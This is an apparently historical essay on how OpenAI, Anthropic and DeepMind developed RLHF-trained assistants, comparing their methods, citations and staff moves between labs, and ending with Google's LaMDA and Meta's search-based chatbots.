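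| Supervised stage | 6,209 demonstrations | 12,725 example answers | None (context distillation instead) | Replies that raters preferred, conversations that broke no rule |
| Human judgement | Better of two answers | Ranking of 4 to 9 outputs | Better of two replies, or the more harmful one in red teaming | Best of (usually) four replies, plus verdicts on single rules |
| Reward models | One, the same size as the policy | One, 6B | One, up to 52B | Three, 70B with shared layers: two for preferences, one for rules |
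| Algorithm | PPO | PPO, plus updates on ordinary text | PPO | A2C |
| KL penalty | Part of the reward, weight 0.02 | Part of the reward, weight 0.02 | Part of the reward, weight 0.001 | Separate term in the loss, weight 0.2 |
| Best-of-n | 64, in the final system | None | Usually 16, to collect data | 8, in the final system |
| Search | Bing, with many actions per question | None | None | Google, one page fragment per answer |
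| Harmlessness data | None | None | 44,000 red-teaming comparisons | 14,576 probing conversations |

Some of the matches here are not evidence of contact, because two labs could easily make the same decision independently when the task left them almost no choice. A match is stronger evidence when a team could just as well have done something else, although even then both labs may only have read the same paper.

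### What the task dictated

Bai and colleagues believed that the only essential steps in the method were collecting human feedback, training a reward model on it, and reinforcement learning. The four systems share these steps by choice, since a lab can build an assistant without them. When Google's researchers trained LaMDA, a dialogue model described in January 2022, they asked people for absolute ratings instead of comparisons and used no reinforcement learning. Meta's BlenderBot 3 also learned from absolute judgements, as Glaese and colleagues point out.

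Many of the methods the papers share follow from the decision to learn from comparisons. All the papers use the loss that goes with the Bradley–Terry formula. The formula dates from 1952, and Menick and colleagues treat the loss as standard, so its use doesn't show where a lab got it. Every team rewarded the policy only at the end of an answer because a reward model scores finished answers. Every team also needed some way to stop the policy from exploiting the reward model.

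Only some of the papers needed the supervised stage. WebGPT did, because a model trained only on web text would not have learned the browser's commands, and GopherCite had to learn a special notation for quotations. InstructGPT did not need the stage, but its researchers were following the 2020 summarization work. A month after their paper came out, Anthropic showed that an assistant could do well without the stage, so it was evidently not copying OpenAI's recipe step by step.

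### What could have gone another way

Anthropic's researchers used the reward model's score directly as the reward because earlier work had, while admitting that there was "no good reason" to. The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty shows how little reason there was. For two answers A and B to the same prompt, it gives

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{opt}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{opt}}(B)} = \frac{\rho(A)}{\rho(B)}\left(\frac{P(A \text{ preferred to } B)}{P(B \text{ preferred to } A)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

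If β were 1, the raw score would have a natural meaning. If people preferred A to B three times out of four, training would make A three times as likely, relative to B, as it was at the start. But OpenAI's teams set β to 0.02, which changes that factor from 3 to 3^50, and Anthropic's 0.001 changes it to 3^1,000, though real training stops long before it gets there. At such settings the score is just a number that rises with quality, and some other increasing function might work as well or better.

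A lab could, for example, set the reward to the logarithm of the probability that people would prefer an answer to an average one. An answer 2 points above average would then earn 0.57 more than an average answer, while one 2 points below would earn 1.43 less, so the policy would gain more from avoiding bad answers than from improving good ones. Bai and colleagues considered something similar but did not try it.

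Nakano and colleagues also used the raw score, and Ouyang and colleagues only shifted it by a constant so that the labelers' own answers averaged zero. OpenAI and Anthropic thus share the arbitrary habit of not rescaling the score, which Anthropic's researchers trace to the summarization paper. DeepMind's Sparrow team did rescale its scores, because it had to add a preference score to a rule score with a different range.

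The search-based systems WebGPT, GopherCite and Sparrow also all trained on ELI5 questions, though any large collection of open-ended questions would have done. ELI5 is a public dataset that Angela Fan and colleagues assembled in 2019. Other researchers had already built question-answering systems around it, so OpenAI and DeepMind may have picked it because it was the usual choice.

The order of work at DeepMind does not show whether WebGPT led the team to use ELI5. Menick and colleagues ran four rounds of training on short factual questions before the two on ELI5, which would fit the team changing course after reading about WebGPT. But the roughly 5,000 examples they used for supervised fine-tuning already included ELI5 questions.

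Sharing a dataset also creates similarities that look like borrowing but need not be. The Sparrow team left Reddit out of its search results to prevent copying, as the WebGPT team had in its browser, but each team could have thought of this independently.

WebGPT and Anthropic's assistant also share three PPO settings: a clipping parameter of 0.2, which limits how far each update can move the policy; a discount rate of 1; and no entropy bonus, an extra reward for keeping outputs varied. The clipping value is PPO's standard one. The discount rate is less common, but Nakano and colleagues doubted that it made much difference. They left out the entropy bonus because the KL penalty already kept answers varied, in what they thought was a more principled way. That reasoning does not explain Anthropic's choice, because its KL penalty was too weak to have much of this effect. Anthropic may have picked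 up the habit from OpenAI, or settled on it through the trials that Bai and colleagues say they used to choose their settings.

The papers differ on when to stop supervised fine-tuning. Both OpenAI teams continued long after the model began to get worse at predicting held-out examples, because its reward model scores kept improving. InstructGPT's researchers made 16 passes through the data, although the model was overfitting after one, and they credited an earlier OpenAI project on summarizing books with the same observation. Menick and colleagues stopped as soon as the held-out measure stopped improving, after slightly less than one pass, to keep the model's answers varied.

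OpenAI's counterintuitive tip is the kind an experienced colleague might pass on, and Nakano and colleagues had published it in an appendix in December 2021. Either nobody at DeepMind had noticed it, or the team cared more about getting varied samples, which best-of-n needs.

DeepMind's other departures originated in the lab. A2C came from a 2016 paper by DeepMind's Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues, just as PPO came from OpenAI's John Schulman, a co-author of both WebGPT and InstructGPT. Menick and colleagues credit the form of their KL penalty to Ziegler and colleagues, but also to a 2018 DeepMind paper by Simon Schmitt and colleagues, who had trained new agents to stay close to an already trained "teacher". Glaese and colleagues call Sparrow's frozen starting model the teacher. These choices are still part of the method's shared history, because the 2017 paper that DeepMind wrote with OpenAI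 had used A2C for the Atari games.

Some matches are coincidences. Labelers agreed with one another 73% of the time on WebGPT's answers and 73% on InstructGPT's. In 2020, the researchers on the summarization project also agreed with one another 73% of the time. The tasks were quite different, and the WebGPT team counted ties as half an agreement, so there is no reason to expect the same number.

### Who cited whom

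Nakano and colleagues wrote that they followed Stiennon and colleagues in both reward model training and reinforcement learning. They credited a 2021 proposal by Donald Metzler and colleagues at Google with the idea of using references to judge accuracy, so DeepMind could have found the idea in print without WebGPT. They suggested debate between models to deal with cherry-picked evidence, and described such debate as a simple case of recursive reward modeling, which DeepMind had proposed in 2018.

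Three months later, Ouyang and colleagues drew on work from all three labs. They took their method from Ziegler and colleagues and Stiennon and colleagues. They took their aim, a model that acts in line with its user's intentions, from DeepMind's 2018 paper, and the criteria of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness from Askell and colleagues.

The InstructGPT paper describes Askell and colleagues' paper as concurrent work. That is fair for the method, since OpenAI had given customers an instruction-following model in January 2021, eleven months before Anthropic's paper appeared. But InstructGPT took its criteria of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness from Anthropic's paper. They may have come through Amanda Askell, who worked on InstructGPT before moving to Anthropic and is an author of both papers.

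Also in March 2022, Menick and colleagues described WebGPT as "partly concurrent" with GopherCite, and the dates support this. The two papers appeared only about three months apart, and GopherCite went through six rounds of rating and training. A team that started after reading about WebGPT would have had two weeks for each round and no time to write the paper. Menick and colleagues did borrow one convention from WebGPT, citing Nakano and colleagues: when they compared GopherCite's answers with people's, they counted a tie as half a point for each side. They also pointed out that learning from preferences was older than any of the three labs' work on it, with papers going back to 2011.

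In April, Bai and colleagues followed Stiennon and colleagues' approach to reinforcement learning and named InstructGPT and LaMDA as the two projects most like their own. They thought their project differed from InstructGPT mainly because InstructGPT had no training for harmlessness. As far as they knew, they were the first to study the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. They also published their assistant's answers to sample prompts from the InstructGPT and LaMDA papers so that readers could compare the answers.

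In September, Glaese and colleagues described their reinforcement learning as similar to Anthropic's and listed what they had added, including search, self-play, detailed rules and hostile questions written by a language model. They wrote their own opening prompt, which, unlike Anthropic's, showed the assistant turning down requests to avoid harm. They acknowledged that their rules resembled the safety objectives Google had written for LaMDA. They still cited Stiennon and colleagues for the cycle of training a model, collecting judgements of its outputs and training again.

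In March, DeepMind's researchers called the method "reinforcement learning from human preferences", or RLHP, but in September they called it RLHF, as OpenAI and Anthropic did.

The citations therefore show that the labs borrowed from one another. Anthropic and DeepMind took the method from OpenAI, which took its stated aim from DeepMind and its criteria from Anthropic.

### Helpful, harmless and what became of honest

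Anthropic's criteria of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness spread quickly, and every lab that used them had trouble with honesty. Askell and colleagues had meant it to cover a model's claims about itself as well as its claims about the world. Ouyang and colleagues could not see how to measure that, because it would mean comparing what a model writes with what it believes, and nobody could determine what a large neural network believes. They measured truthfulness instead, by counting invented facts and using the TruthfulQA questions.

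Anthropic's own team set honesty aside in April. It told its crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful", but expected other techniques to improve honesty more than human feedback could. Five months later Glaese and colleagues replaced "honest" with "correct" because their methods did not address honesty directly. They thought addressing it would require tools for finding out what a model knows internally.

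This agreement is poor evidence that the labs were in contact, because any lab using this method would face the same problem. A labeler who sees only the text cannot tell whether the model believes it.

OpenAI also changed how it assessed harmlessness. At first its labelers marked outputs as potentially harmful, but this took too much guessing about how customers would use the text. OpenAI then asked narrower questions, such as whether the output denigrated a protected group or would be inappropriate from a customer assistant. DeepMind also moved from a broad question to narrow ones, and its experiment with specific and general rules measured the difficulty that OpenAI had run into. Only Anthropic left the broad question to its workers. OpenAI and DeepMind seem to have met the same practical problem and solved it in similar ways, though OpenAI started from its labelers' confusion and DeepMind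 largely from published lists of harms.

### The same result in separate labs

Best-of-n improved both WebGPT and GopherCite more than reinforcement learning did, and the Sparrow experiments suggest something similar. Raters found 68% of answers plausible and supported when DeepMind's reinforcement-learning model chose between two drafts, and 71% when the prompted model, with no reinforcement learning, chose among eight. With around 300 answers in each group, that gap is within the margin of error, but it suggests that using a reward model to choose among more drafts could match a good deal of training.

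Anthropic's result is the exception. Its final models, produced by weeks of repeated retraining, seemed to do about as well as best-of-64 or better. One possible reason is that the retraining gave its reward model comparisons between outputs of models trained with reinforcement learning, which WebGPT's reward model mostly lacked.

The explanation fits, but the evidence for it is weak. Anthropic compared models from different stages of the project, with different data and settings, and Bai and colleagues called the comparison very rough. DeepMind also kept collecting ratings of its newest models for GopherCite, yet reinforcement learning still did worse on factual questions.

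Replication of this kind shows that each lab tested the method for itself and was willing to depart from the standard version. It cannot show that a lab worked alone, because two teams that run the same experiment should get the same result wherever they learned of the method.

### What each lab published

None of the three labs released the models themselves. Beyond that they differed a good deal.

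Nakano and colleagues published the most material that a rival could use. Besides the 19,578 comparisons, they gave the settings for every training method, when they stopped training each size of model, and their instructions to contractors. Among the settings, they found that the size of each update mattered most. Collecting more data before each round of updates, and splitting it into more batches, slowed the policy's early drift from its starting point, which made the exact weight of the KL penalty less important.

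For InstructGPT, OpenAI released sample outputs on public tests, but not the customers' prompts or the labelers' rankings. DeepMind printed GopherCite's answers to its test questions with the raters' verdicts. For Sparrow, it printed all 23 rules, the opening prompts, and transcripts and ratings of the 200 conversations its researchers had fact-checked. Anthropic released its helpfulness comparisons and main training settings, and printed many of its assistant's answers, each ranked in the middle of 17 answers.

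Anthropic's researchers trained reward models on a mixture of their own comparisons and those OpenAI had released with the 2020 summarization paper, and found no loss of accuracy on either set. Because OpenAI's data was public, anyone with a large language model could have done the same.

Bai and colleagues complained that such releases did not seem to be standard practice among alignment researchers, "as evidenced by some recent work", and that knowledge about how to align advanced systems would stay "siloed within many independent organizations". They suspected that companies would train on their users' data and then cite privacy to justify keeping everything secret. They wanted labs to keep alignment data separate from commercial data and share it openly, and they suggested that an independent organization with legal, ethical and cultural expertise might build a high-quality dataset for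 everyone. They named no company, but InstructGPT, which had come out a month earlier and was trained mostly on customers' prompts, fits the description.

Their argument has a weak point. They accepted that a language model could do harm in the wrong hands, but claimed that "no such argument can be made for alignment data". A page later they noted that anyone able to train a model to be harmless can reverse the sign of the reward and train it to be harmful, as a bug had done by accident for Ziegler and colleagues. Red-teaming comparisons, which Anthropic held back at first, would be well suited to training a harmful model.

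### What the papers leave out

Papers record the settings that worked and seldom the runs that failed. Bai and colleagues wrote that experienced practitioners know "a large variety of tweaks and tricks", found by experiment, that can greatly improve the stability of training. They added that they had little experience of applying reinforcement learning to large generative models, and that some of their runs had been unstable. This is surprising, because their team included someone who had co-written all three early papers. Perhaps they were being modest, or perhaps lessons from models of a few billion parameters did not carry over to one with 52 billion. Either way, any know-how they brought from OpenAI was not enough to make the training easy.

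One paper can also influence another without being cited. The wording that the InstructGPT paper shares with the WebGPT paper is probably an example. In a more doubtful example, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic advised others in April 2022 not to repeat their mistake of having red-teaming workers pick the more harmful reply. In DeepMind's Sparrow paper that September, raters always picked the best reply and reported broken rules in a separate task. DeepMind may have taken the advice, or it may have settled on this arrangement long before April.

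A citation doesn't show whether a researcher only read a paper or also discussed it with the people who wrote it. When researchers call their own work "concurrent," the word also protects their claim to have had the idea first. WebGPT cites no paper from Anthropic, but it thanks Jared Kaplan, who led Anthropic's work on its assistant, for discussions and comments on drafts.

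## Staff who moved between the labs, and their contacts

Only 14 people wrote the three early papers on training with human feedback, because several worked on more than one. By the time the assistants came out, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind each employed at least one of the 14.

### Six people who changed employer

The 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues had authors from two of the labs. Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei worked at OpenAI, while Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg worked at DeepMind. The sixth author, Tom Brown, gave only a private email address. In 2019, Brown and his seven co-authors on the paper by Ziegler and colleagues were all at OpenAI. The table shows who then moved, including Amanda Askell, who wrote none of the early papers but worked on assistants at two labs.

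| Person | Early papers | Move | When | Assistants worked on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | 2017, 2019, 2020 | OpenAI to Anthropic | December 2020 | Anthropic's |
| Tom Brown | 2017, 2019 | OpenAI to Anthropic | 2020 | Anthropic's |
| Amanda Askell | None | OpenAI to Anthropic | By December 2021 | InstructGPT, Anthropic's |
| Geoffrey Irving | 2019 | OpenAI to DeepMind | Between September 2019 and March 2021 | GopherCite, Sparrow |
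| Jan Leike | 2017 | DeepMind to OpenAI | Early 2021 | InstructGPT |
| Paul Christiano | 2017, 2019, 2020 | OpenAI to the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit he founded | Early 2021 | InstructGPT |

Some of these dates are approximate. Irving moved from OpenAI to DeepMind sometime between the September 2019 paper, which he worked on at OpenAI, and March 2021, when he was the last author of DeepMind's paper on language agents. Ouyang and colleagues noted that Askell and Christiano did their work on InstructGPT before leaving OpenAI. Askell was the first author of Anthropic's December 2021 paper.

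OpenAI (2020) announced on December 29, 2020, that Dario Amodei, its vice president of research, was leaving after nearly five years. He and "a handful of OpenAI colleagues" were planning a project that would probably focus more on research than on products. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he looked forward to "a collaborative relationship" with them. The project became Anthropic, which seven former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*. All seven had left OpenAI in 2020, according to Palazzolo's *Anthropic*, an organization chart in The Information. Six of them co-wrote Anthropic's April 2022 paper, which thanks the seventh, Daniela Amodei, for her support.

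Dario Amodei left OpenAI less than four months after he and his co-authors published their work on summarization. Anthropic published its assistant paper about 15 months after he left. He knew the method as it stood at the end of 2020 but could not have brought along what OpenAI learned in 2021, when it did much of its work on InstructGPT and WebGPT.

### What Anthropic's founders brought with them

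One way to measure what moved is to count how many authors of each assistant paper had also worked on earlier OpenAI projects.

| Paper | Authors | Also wrote an early human-feedback paper | Also wrote the GPT-3 paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 18 | 2 (Ouyang, Wu) | 4 |
| InstructGPT | 20 | 5 (Christiano, Leike, Lowe, Ouyang, Wu) | 3 |
| Anthropic's assistant | 31 | 2 (Amodei, Brown) | 8 |
| Sparrow | 34 | 1 (Irving) | 0 |

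By this count, Anthropic had as many early human-feedback authors as WebGPT, an OpenAI project. The count makes the two look more alike than they were, because the WebGPT team could also ask colleagues outside its author list. But Anthropic's paper has more of GPT-3's authors than OpenAI's two assistant papers combined.

Of those eight people, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish, Tom Henighan, Brown and Ben Mann all worked on pretraining Anthropic's language models, according to the list of contributions in Bai and colleagues' paper. Anthropic trained those models in much the same way as GPT-3, and had one with 52 billion parameters by December 2021, within a year of its founding. Expertise in pretraining is probably the clearest example of something that reached Anthropic through people. The published method for training with human feedback was of little use without a large language model, and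 few people had built one in 2021.

The first four people named on the 2020 summarization paper, Nisan Stiennon, Long Ouyang, Jeff Wu and Daniel Ziegler, did not move by this count, since none of them is an author of Anthropic's assistant paper or DeepMind's. Ziegler and Stiennon had also been the joint first authors in 2019. If the order of names reflects who did the daily work, these four knew the most about how such training runs go wrong.

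### Who wrote Anthropic's training code

People who had not worked on OpenAI's early papers did most of the hands-on work at Anthropic. Yuntao Bai ran most of the experiments with reinforcement learning from human feedback and many of those on reward models. Andy Jones and Kamal Ndousse built the software for reinforcement learning on large models, the PPO code and the tools for monitoring runs. Saurav Kadavath trained the versions that write code, and Anna Chen and Shauna Kravec helped with the reinforcement learning. Kaplan, who conceived and led the project, had not written any of the three papers either.

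Bai had been a theoretical physicist. Jones had trained many agents to play the board game Hex for *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), a study of how playing strength grows with computing power. Ndousse did have a link to OpenAI, having been in the 2020 class of its scholars programme, which paid newcomers to study machine learning for a few months. There Ndousse studied agents that learn by watching one another. Two other scholars from that class, Pamela Mishkin and Katarina Slama, co-wrote the InstructGPT paper. Ndousse also wrote a paper with Natasha Jaques, whose work was the source of the KL penalty that Ziegler and colleagues used.

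Jones and Ndousse knew reinforcement learning before they came to Anthropic, but they had learned it on games and small simulated worlds. This helps explain why a team that included Amodei described itself as inexperienced with reinforcement learning on large generative models. That description was probably accurate for most of the people doing the work.

The same list, however, shows that both early authors worked in areas where their experience would have counted, because unpublished know-how is most useful there. Amodei "led efforts to build and test the RL infrastructure". Brown led the engineering, including the stability and design of the reinforcement learning systems.

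It is hard to say how much the two of them passed on. Anthropic's occasionally unstable runs, tiny KL penalty and loose supervision of labelers don't suggest that they handed over a detailed procedure. But Amodei had already seen the method work on summaries, so he had good reason to commit people and computing to it when the company was only months old. A team that knew the method only from papers might have wanted a longer trial first.

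### Irving at DeepMind and Leike at OpenAI

Irving's role at DeepMind looks similar to Amodei's at Anthropic. Amelia Glaese and colleagues name him as one of Sparrow's three supervisors, with Lisa Anne Hendricks and Nat McAleese. They credit him with work on the search system and on running the data collection and its ethics, but not with the reinforcement learning or the reward models, which McAleese, Glaese and their colleagues built.

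Irving was closer to the technical work on GopherCite, DeepMind's earlier system. He helped design its training and wrote the first version of the software that kept its quotations exact. His OpenAI experience would have been most useful there, since GopherCite was DeepMind's first attempt at the method on text.

Irving had already worked with DeepMind researchers before he joined the lab. In 2018, while he was still at OpenAI, he and Amodei wrote a paper with Leike, Legg and others at DeepMind on learning Atari games from human preferences. One of those co-authors, Toby Pohlen, later worked on the software that served DeepMind's language models, and the Sparrow team thanked him for it. Four of the paper's six authors were already at DeepMind, so the lab had people who knew how to train a reward model on comparisons. It may have lacked experience of doing this with text, which Irving had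 from the 2019 paper.

Irving's earlier work shows most clearly in the Sparrow paper's ideas about how people should supervise AI. In 2018 he, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate between models as a way to help people judge answers, and the Sparrow paper suggests debate as a next step for Sparrow. In 2019 Irving and Askell argued in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that safety research depends on understanding how human judges think. The Sparrow paper cites that essay in a section calling for more cognitive science. Irving and Askell wrote the essay at OpenAI, but by the end of 2021 Irving was at DeepMind and Askell was at Anthropic.

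Leike moved from DeepMind to OpenAI, where he co-led the InstructGPT team. He had been first author of the DeepMind paper from which InstructGPT took its aim. Askell was first author of the Anthropic paper from which it took its criteria, and was also an author of InstructGPT. InstructGPT's citations of these papers therefore partly reflect two researchers bringing their own ideas to the project, or keeping them consistent with their work elsewhere, not just OpenAI borrowing from two rivals.

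### Reading each other's drafts

People at OpenAI and Anthropic also stayed in touch after the split. The acknowledgements record the following contacts on the assistant papers.

| Paper | Thanks to people at, or formerly at, another lab |
|---|---|
| WebGPT, December 2021 | Kaplan (Anthropic), for discussions and comments on drafts; Amodei (Anthropic), for suggesting work on factual inaccuracy |
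| Anthropic's first paper, December 2021 | Leike and Wu (OpenAI), for comments on the draft; Christiano (formerly OpenAI), for discussions |
| InstructGPT, March 2022 | Kaplan and Mann (Anthropic), for feedback on the paper |
| Anthropic's assistant, April 2022 | Hilton, Leike and Wu (OpenAI) and Christiano (formerly OpenAI), for feedback on the draft |
| Sparrow, September 2022 | Deep Ganguli (Anthropic), for comments on the draft |

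Bai and colleagues at Anthropic thanked six people for feedback on their draft, four of whom co-wrote InstructGPT. The InstructGPT team in turn thanked two people who co-wrote Anthropic's paper. The two projects ran at the same time, and members of each team had probably read the other's work before it was published. OpenAI's paper came out in March 2022 and Anthropic's in April.

Comments on a draft usually come too late to change how a team trained its model. Ganguli had led the collection of red-teaming data at Anthropic and could have passed on the company's advice against having workers pick the more harmful reply, but DeepMind had already collected its data by the time he read a draft of the Sparrow paper.

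The exchange around Anthropic's December 2021 paper could have mattered more, because Leike and Wu were then working on InstructGPT and both labs had time to use what they heard. Neither paper shows that either lab did, and the labs went on to train quite different reward models.

In the WebGPT paper, Nakano and colleagues thank Amodei for suggesting work on factual inaccuracy in language models, but they don't say when he suggested it. If he did so before he left OpenAI, as seems likely, a future founder of Anthropic helped set the direction of OpenAI's first assistant.

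Judging by its acknowledgements, DeepMind had much less contact with the other two labs. The Sparrow team thanked one person at Anthropic and nobody at OpenAI. Ethan Perez was another link. He had recently been first author of the DeepMind paper that supplied GopherCite's reinforcement learning setup. Within a few weeks in the spring of 2022, he discussed GopherCite with its team and gave Bai and colleagues feedback on their draft. He later joined Anthropic.

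### How much a new recruit usually brings

Economists have studied such moves in other industries, where there are enough of them to measure. Jasjit Singh and Ajay Agrawal's *Recruiting for Ideas* (2011) compared how often firms cited an inventor's earlier patents before and after hiring the inventor, using similar patents by people who had not moved as a control. After the move, the new employer cited the recruit's earlier patents about 219% more, or a little over three times as often.

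Almost half of that increase came from the recruits citing their own earlier work. The rest of the firm still used those inventions roughly twice as much as before, so colleagues did learn something. But the recruits' own share stayed large for years, although one might have expected it to shrink as the knowledge spread.

This fits parts of the record at the three labs rather well. Leike's aim in the InstructGPT paper and Irving's interest in debate and cognitive science are examples of recruits using their own earlier ideas. But Bai, Jones and Ndousse built a working system at Anthropic on a method that Amodei and Brown had helped to develop, which may be a case of colleagues learning from recruits.

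Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Bhaven Sampat studied 9,483 leading academic life scientists in *The Diffusion of Scientific Knowledge across Time and Space* (2012). When one of them moved, scientists at the old institution kept citing the person's earlier articles about as often, and scientists at the new institution cited them markedly more. But patents from the old location cited the departed scientist's work less, and the drop was sharpest for citations of the scientist's own patents. The researchers concluded that knowledge may need more face-to-face contact to reach industry than to reach other academics.

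The AI labs published papers as academics do, so the idea of training on comparisons could spread without anyone moving between labs. But they were also companies trying to make a complicated process work at a large scale, and the results for patents suggest that knowledge of how to do this depends more on people.

Both studies are limited by the fact that firms do not hire at random, and this matters even more for the labs. A company that has decided to enter a field hires people who know it, and would have made some use of those people's inventions anyway. Matching each patent with a similar one only partly corrects for this. DeepMind had set out its plan for learning from human feedback in 2018, and Irving may have joined because the lab already wanted to do the kind of work he did. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI as a group with a research plan, so one can't compare the company with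 what it would have been without them.

### Moves after 2022

Researchers kept changing employers after the assistants came out. Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, the same week as its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever (Fortune, 2024), and joined Anthropic later that month. John Schulman, the lead inventor of PPO, went to Anthropic in August 2024 and left after about half a year. Christiano joined the US government's AI Safety Institute in 2024, and Irving went to its British counterpart. McAleese and Maja Trebacz, two of Sparrow's four lead authors, had moved to OpenAI, where they wrote *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) with Leike and others. Anthropic's seven founders still led the company in November 2026, according to The Week's *Anthropic’s multibillionaire founders* (2026). The moves came too late to explain why the first assistants were alike, but they probably helped keep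 the labs' later methods similar.

### Opportunity and transfer

A career record shows that someone had the chance to pass on what they knew, but not that they did so or that the lab needed it. Jones and Ndousse could have written their PPO code from the 2017 paper by Schulman and colleagues that introduced the algorithm, and from the code OpenAI released with its 2019 work. Or Amodei could have explained to them which settings had caused trouble at OpenAI. The contribution list would be the same in either case.

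Records of moves also miss some contacts. Researchers from all three labs met at conferences, had friends in common and wrote to one another, and papers acknowledge such contact only when somebody thinks to mention it. A lab could learn a useful technique in conversation without any record of it. A long list of acknowledgements may also reflect little more than politeness.

Internal messages, early code and notes from failed runs would settle more of this. If Anthropic's team had started with the summarization project's settings and later changed them, that would be good evidence that the founders had passed on those settings, or at least that the team had started from the published appendix. The published papers give only the final settings.

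## Google's and Meta's assistants of the same period

Google and Meta trained chatbots on people's judgements, but they did not train assistants with RLHF at about the same time as OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind. Both had money, computing power and, by the middle of 2022, language models with well over 100 billion parameters. They could also read everything OpenAI had published about training with human feedback, which suggests that the papers were not enough for a company to train such an assistant.

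Neither company seems to have had anyone who had trained a language model with RLHF. None of the 14 people who wrote the three early papers on the method helped write the papers on Google's LaMDA or on Meta's SeeKeR and BlenderBot 3. There were some contacts, however. Ryan Lowe, who later co-led InstructGPT, had written up a 2018 chatbot competition with Kurt Shuster, Arthur Szlam and Jason Weston, who went on to build both of Meta's systems. The LaMDA team thanked David Luan, a former OpenAI vice president who had co-written the GPT-2 paper with Dario Amodei and Jeff Wu.

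### LaMDA's ratings

LaMDA is a family of chatbot models with up to 137 billion parameters. Half of its training data came from conversations on public forums. In *LaMDA* (January 2022), Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues collected three kinds of human judgements.

The first kind was about quality. Crowdworkers held 6,400 conversations with the model, and five other workers then answered up to three questions about each reply, on whether it made sense in context, was specific to the conversation, and was interesting. A reply needed three votes out of five to pass each question. The researchers asked about more than sense because a program that replies "I don't know" to every question and "Ok" to every statement scores 70% on making sense.

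For safety, Google's researchers wrote a list of things a reply should never contain, including financial advice, slurs and conspiracy theories. Workers held 8,000 more conversations, some ordinary, some on sensitive subjects and some meant to provoke unsafe replies. Three people then checked each reply against the list.

The third kind of judgement was whether a known source supported the model's claims. In 4,000 conversations, the workers looked up these claims, wrote down their search queries and rewrote the replies to match what they found.

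### Choosing a reply without reinforcement learning

All of LaMDA's training was ordinary text prediction. To teach LaMDA to rate replies, the researchers wrote out the conversation, the reply, a label such as "SENSIBLE" and a 1 or a 0, and trained the model to predict the digit. The same network could therefore write replies and score them, and scoring took only a few extra tokens.

In use, the model drafts several replies. The system discards any with too low a predicted chance of being safe and ranks the rest by

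$$\text{score} = 3\,P(\text{sensible}) + P(\text{specific}) + P(\text{interesting})$$

Suppose "I don't know" has probabilities of 0.98, 0.05 and 0.01, for a score of 3.00. A livelier reply with probabilities of 0.85, 0.80 and 0.20 scores 3.55 and ranks higher. If the livelier reply's chance of making sense were only 0.65, it would score 2.95 and rank lower.

The ratings also changed what the model wrote. Thoppilan and colleagues used the model to score 2.5 million turns of conversation from its original training data, then trained it further on the 800,000 that scored well.

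The model learned to check facts in its drafts with a search engine, a calculator and a translator. In one conversation about the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne, the model first wrote that she had inspired Joan Miró. It searched for the two names, found nothing to support the claim, and replaced it with a remark about her background in Japanese flower arranging, with a link.

The table gives the percentage of replies that passed each test.

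| Test | 137B, before fine-tuning | 137B, after quality and safety training | 137B, complete | 2B, complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes sense | 80.2 | 92.8 | 92.3 | 81.8 |
| Specific | 49.8 | 77.1 | 79.0 | 74.8 |
| Interesting | 15.8 | 23.2 | 25.7 | 23.4 |
| Safe | 88.0 | 94.6 | 95.2 | 93.8 |
| Known source for factual claims | 57.9 | 67.9 | 73.2 | 53.0 |

Tuning on a small amount of human judgement cut LaMDA's unsafe replies from 12% to about 5%. It also improved safety more than extra size did, since the fully tuned 2-billion-parameter model was safer than the untuned model almost 70 times its size. The safety test used conversations in which people had tried to provoke the model, but raters judged the replies against Google's own list of safety rules. People with access to search still did much better than LaMDA at backing up their claims.

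LaMDA's method is close to best-of-n. It uses a model trained to predict human judgements to choose among several drafts, but it doesn't use comparisons or reinforcement learning. The idea of ranking several drafts came from Meena, a Google chatbot of 2020 that picked its most probable reply. Thoppilan and colleagues cite none of the three early papers on human feedback. They do cite WebGPT, but describe it as a system that learns to imitate people, which is accurate for the version that OpenAI presented as its best. They may well have read the earlier papers, but their paper makes LaMDA look like a development of Google's own work.

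### Search and corrections at Meta

Meta's dialogue researchers had started with the problem of stale and invented facts. *Language Models that Seek for Knowledge* (Shuster, Komeili and colleagues, 2022) described SeeKeR, which uses one model three times for each reply. The model first writes a search query, then copies out the most relevant passage from the top five pages, and finally writes a reply using that passage. The researchers trained each step on examples, including 42,306 search queries that people had written during conversations. They used human ratings only to test SeeKeR, not to train it.

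Crowdworkers found 46% of SeeKeR's replies knowledgeable, compared with 28% for Meta's previous chatbot, BlenderBot 2, which had about the same number of parameters. The team also built a 1.5-billion-parameter version that continues a given text, and compared it with a 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT on 100 subjects in the news in January 2022. Recent events appeared in 15% of SeeKeR's continuations and 4% of InstructGPT's. InstructGPT's continuations more often contained something true (58% against 43%), but they also contained something false slightly more often (62% against 58%).

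Meta began using human feedback with BlenderBot 3, in August 2022. Xu, Ung and colleagues (2022) ran the experiments behind it, reported in *Learning New Skills after Deployment*. They asked 152 people to propose tasks for a chatbot with internet access and collected 1,108, such as finding hypoallergenic small dogs. Other workers then tried to complete the tasks with several of Meta's chatbots, marking each reply good or bad. If a reply was bad, the worker explained why and chose whether the search query, the use of the results or something else had gone wrong. The worker then supplied a better query, pointed to the relevant passage or wrote a better reply, and the conversation carried on as if the chatbot had got it right. Even a weak chatbot could therefore reach the end of a task and collect feedback along the way. Meta published the data, over 210,000 messages in more than 14,000 conversations.

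The researchers then compared methods of learning from the same conversations. One method, DIRECTOR, gives the model a second output layer that estimates how suitable each possible next word is, and combines this estimate with the word's ordinary probability. The table shows the percentage of replies that workers marked good.

| What the model learned from | BlenderBot 2 | SeeKeR |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 33.2 | 49.3 |
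| Written comments | 37.0 | 51.3 |
| Better final replies | 40.3 | 52.2 |
| Corrections to each step | 42.0 | 56.7 |
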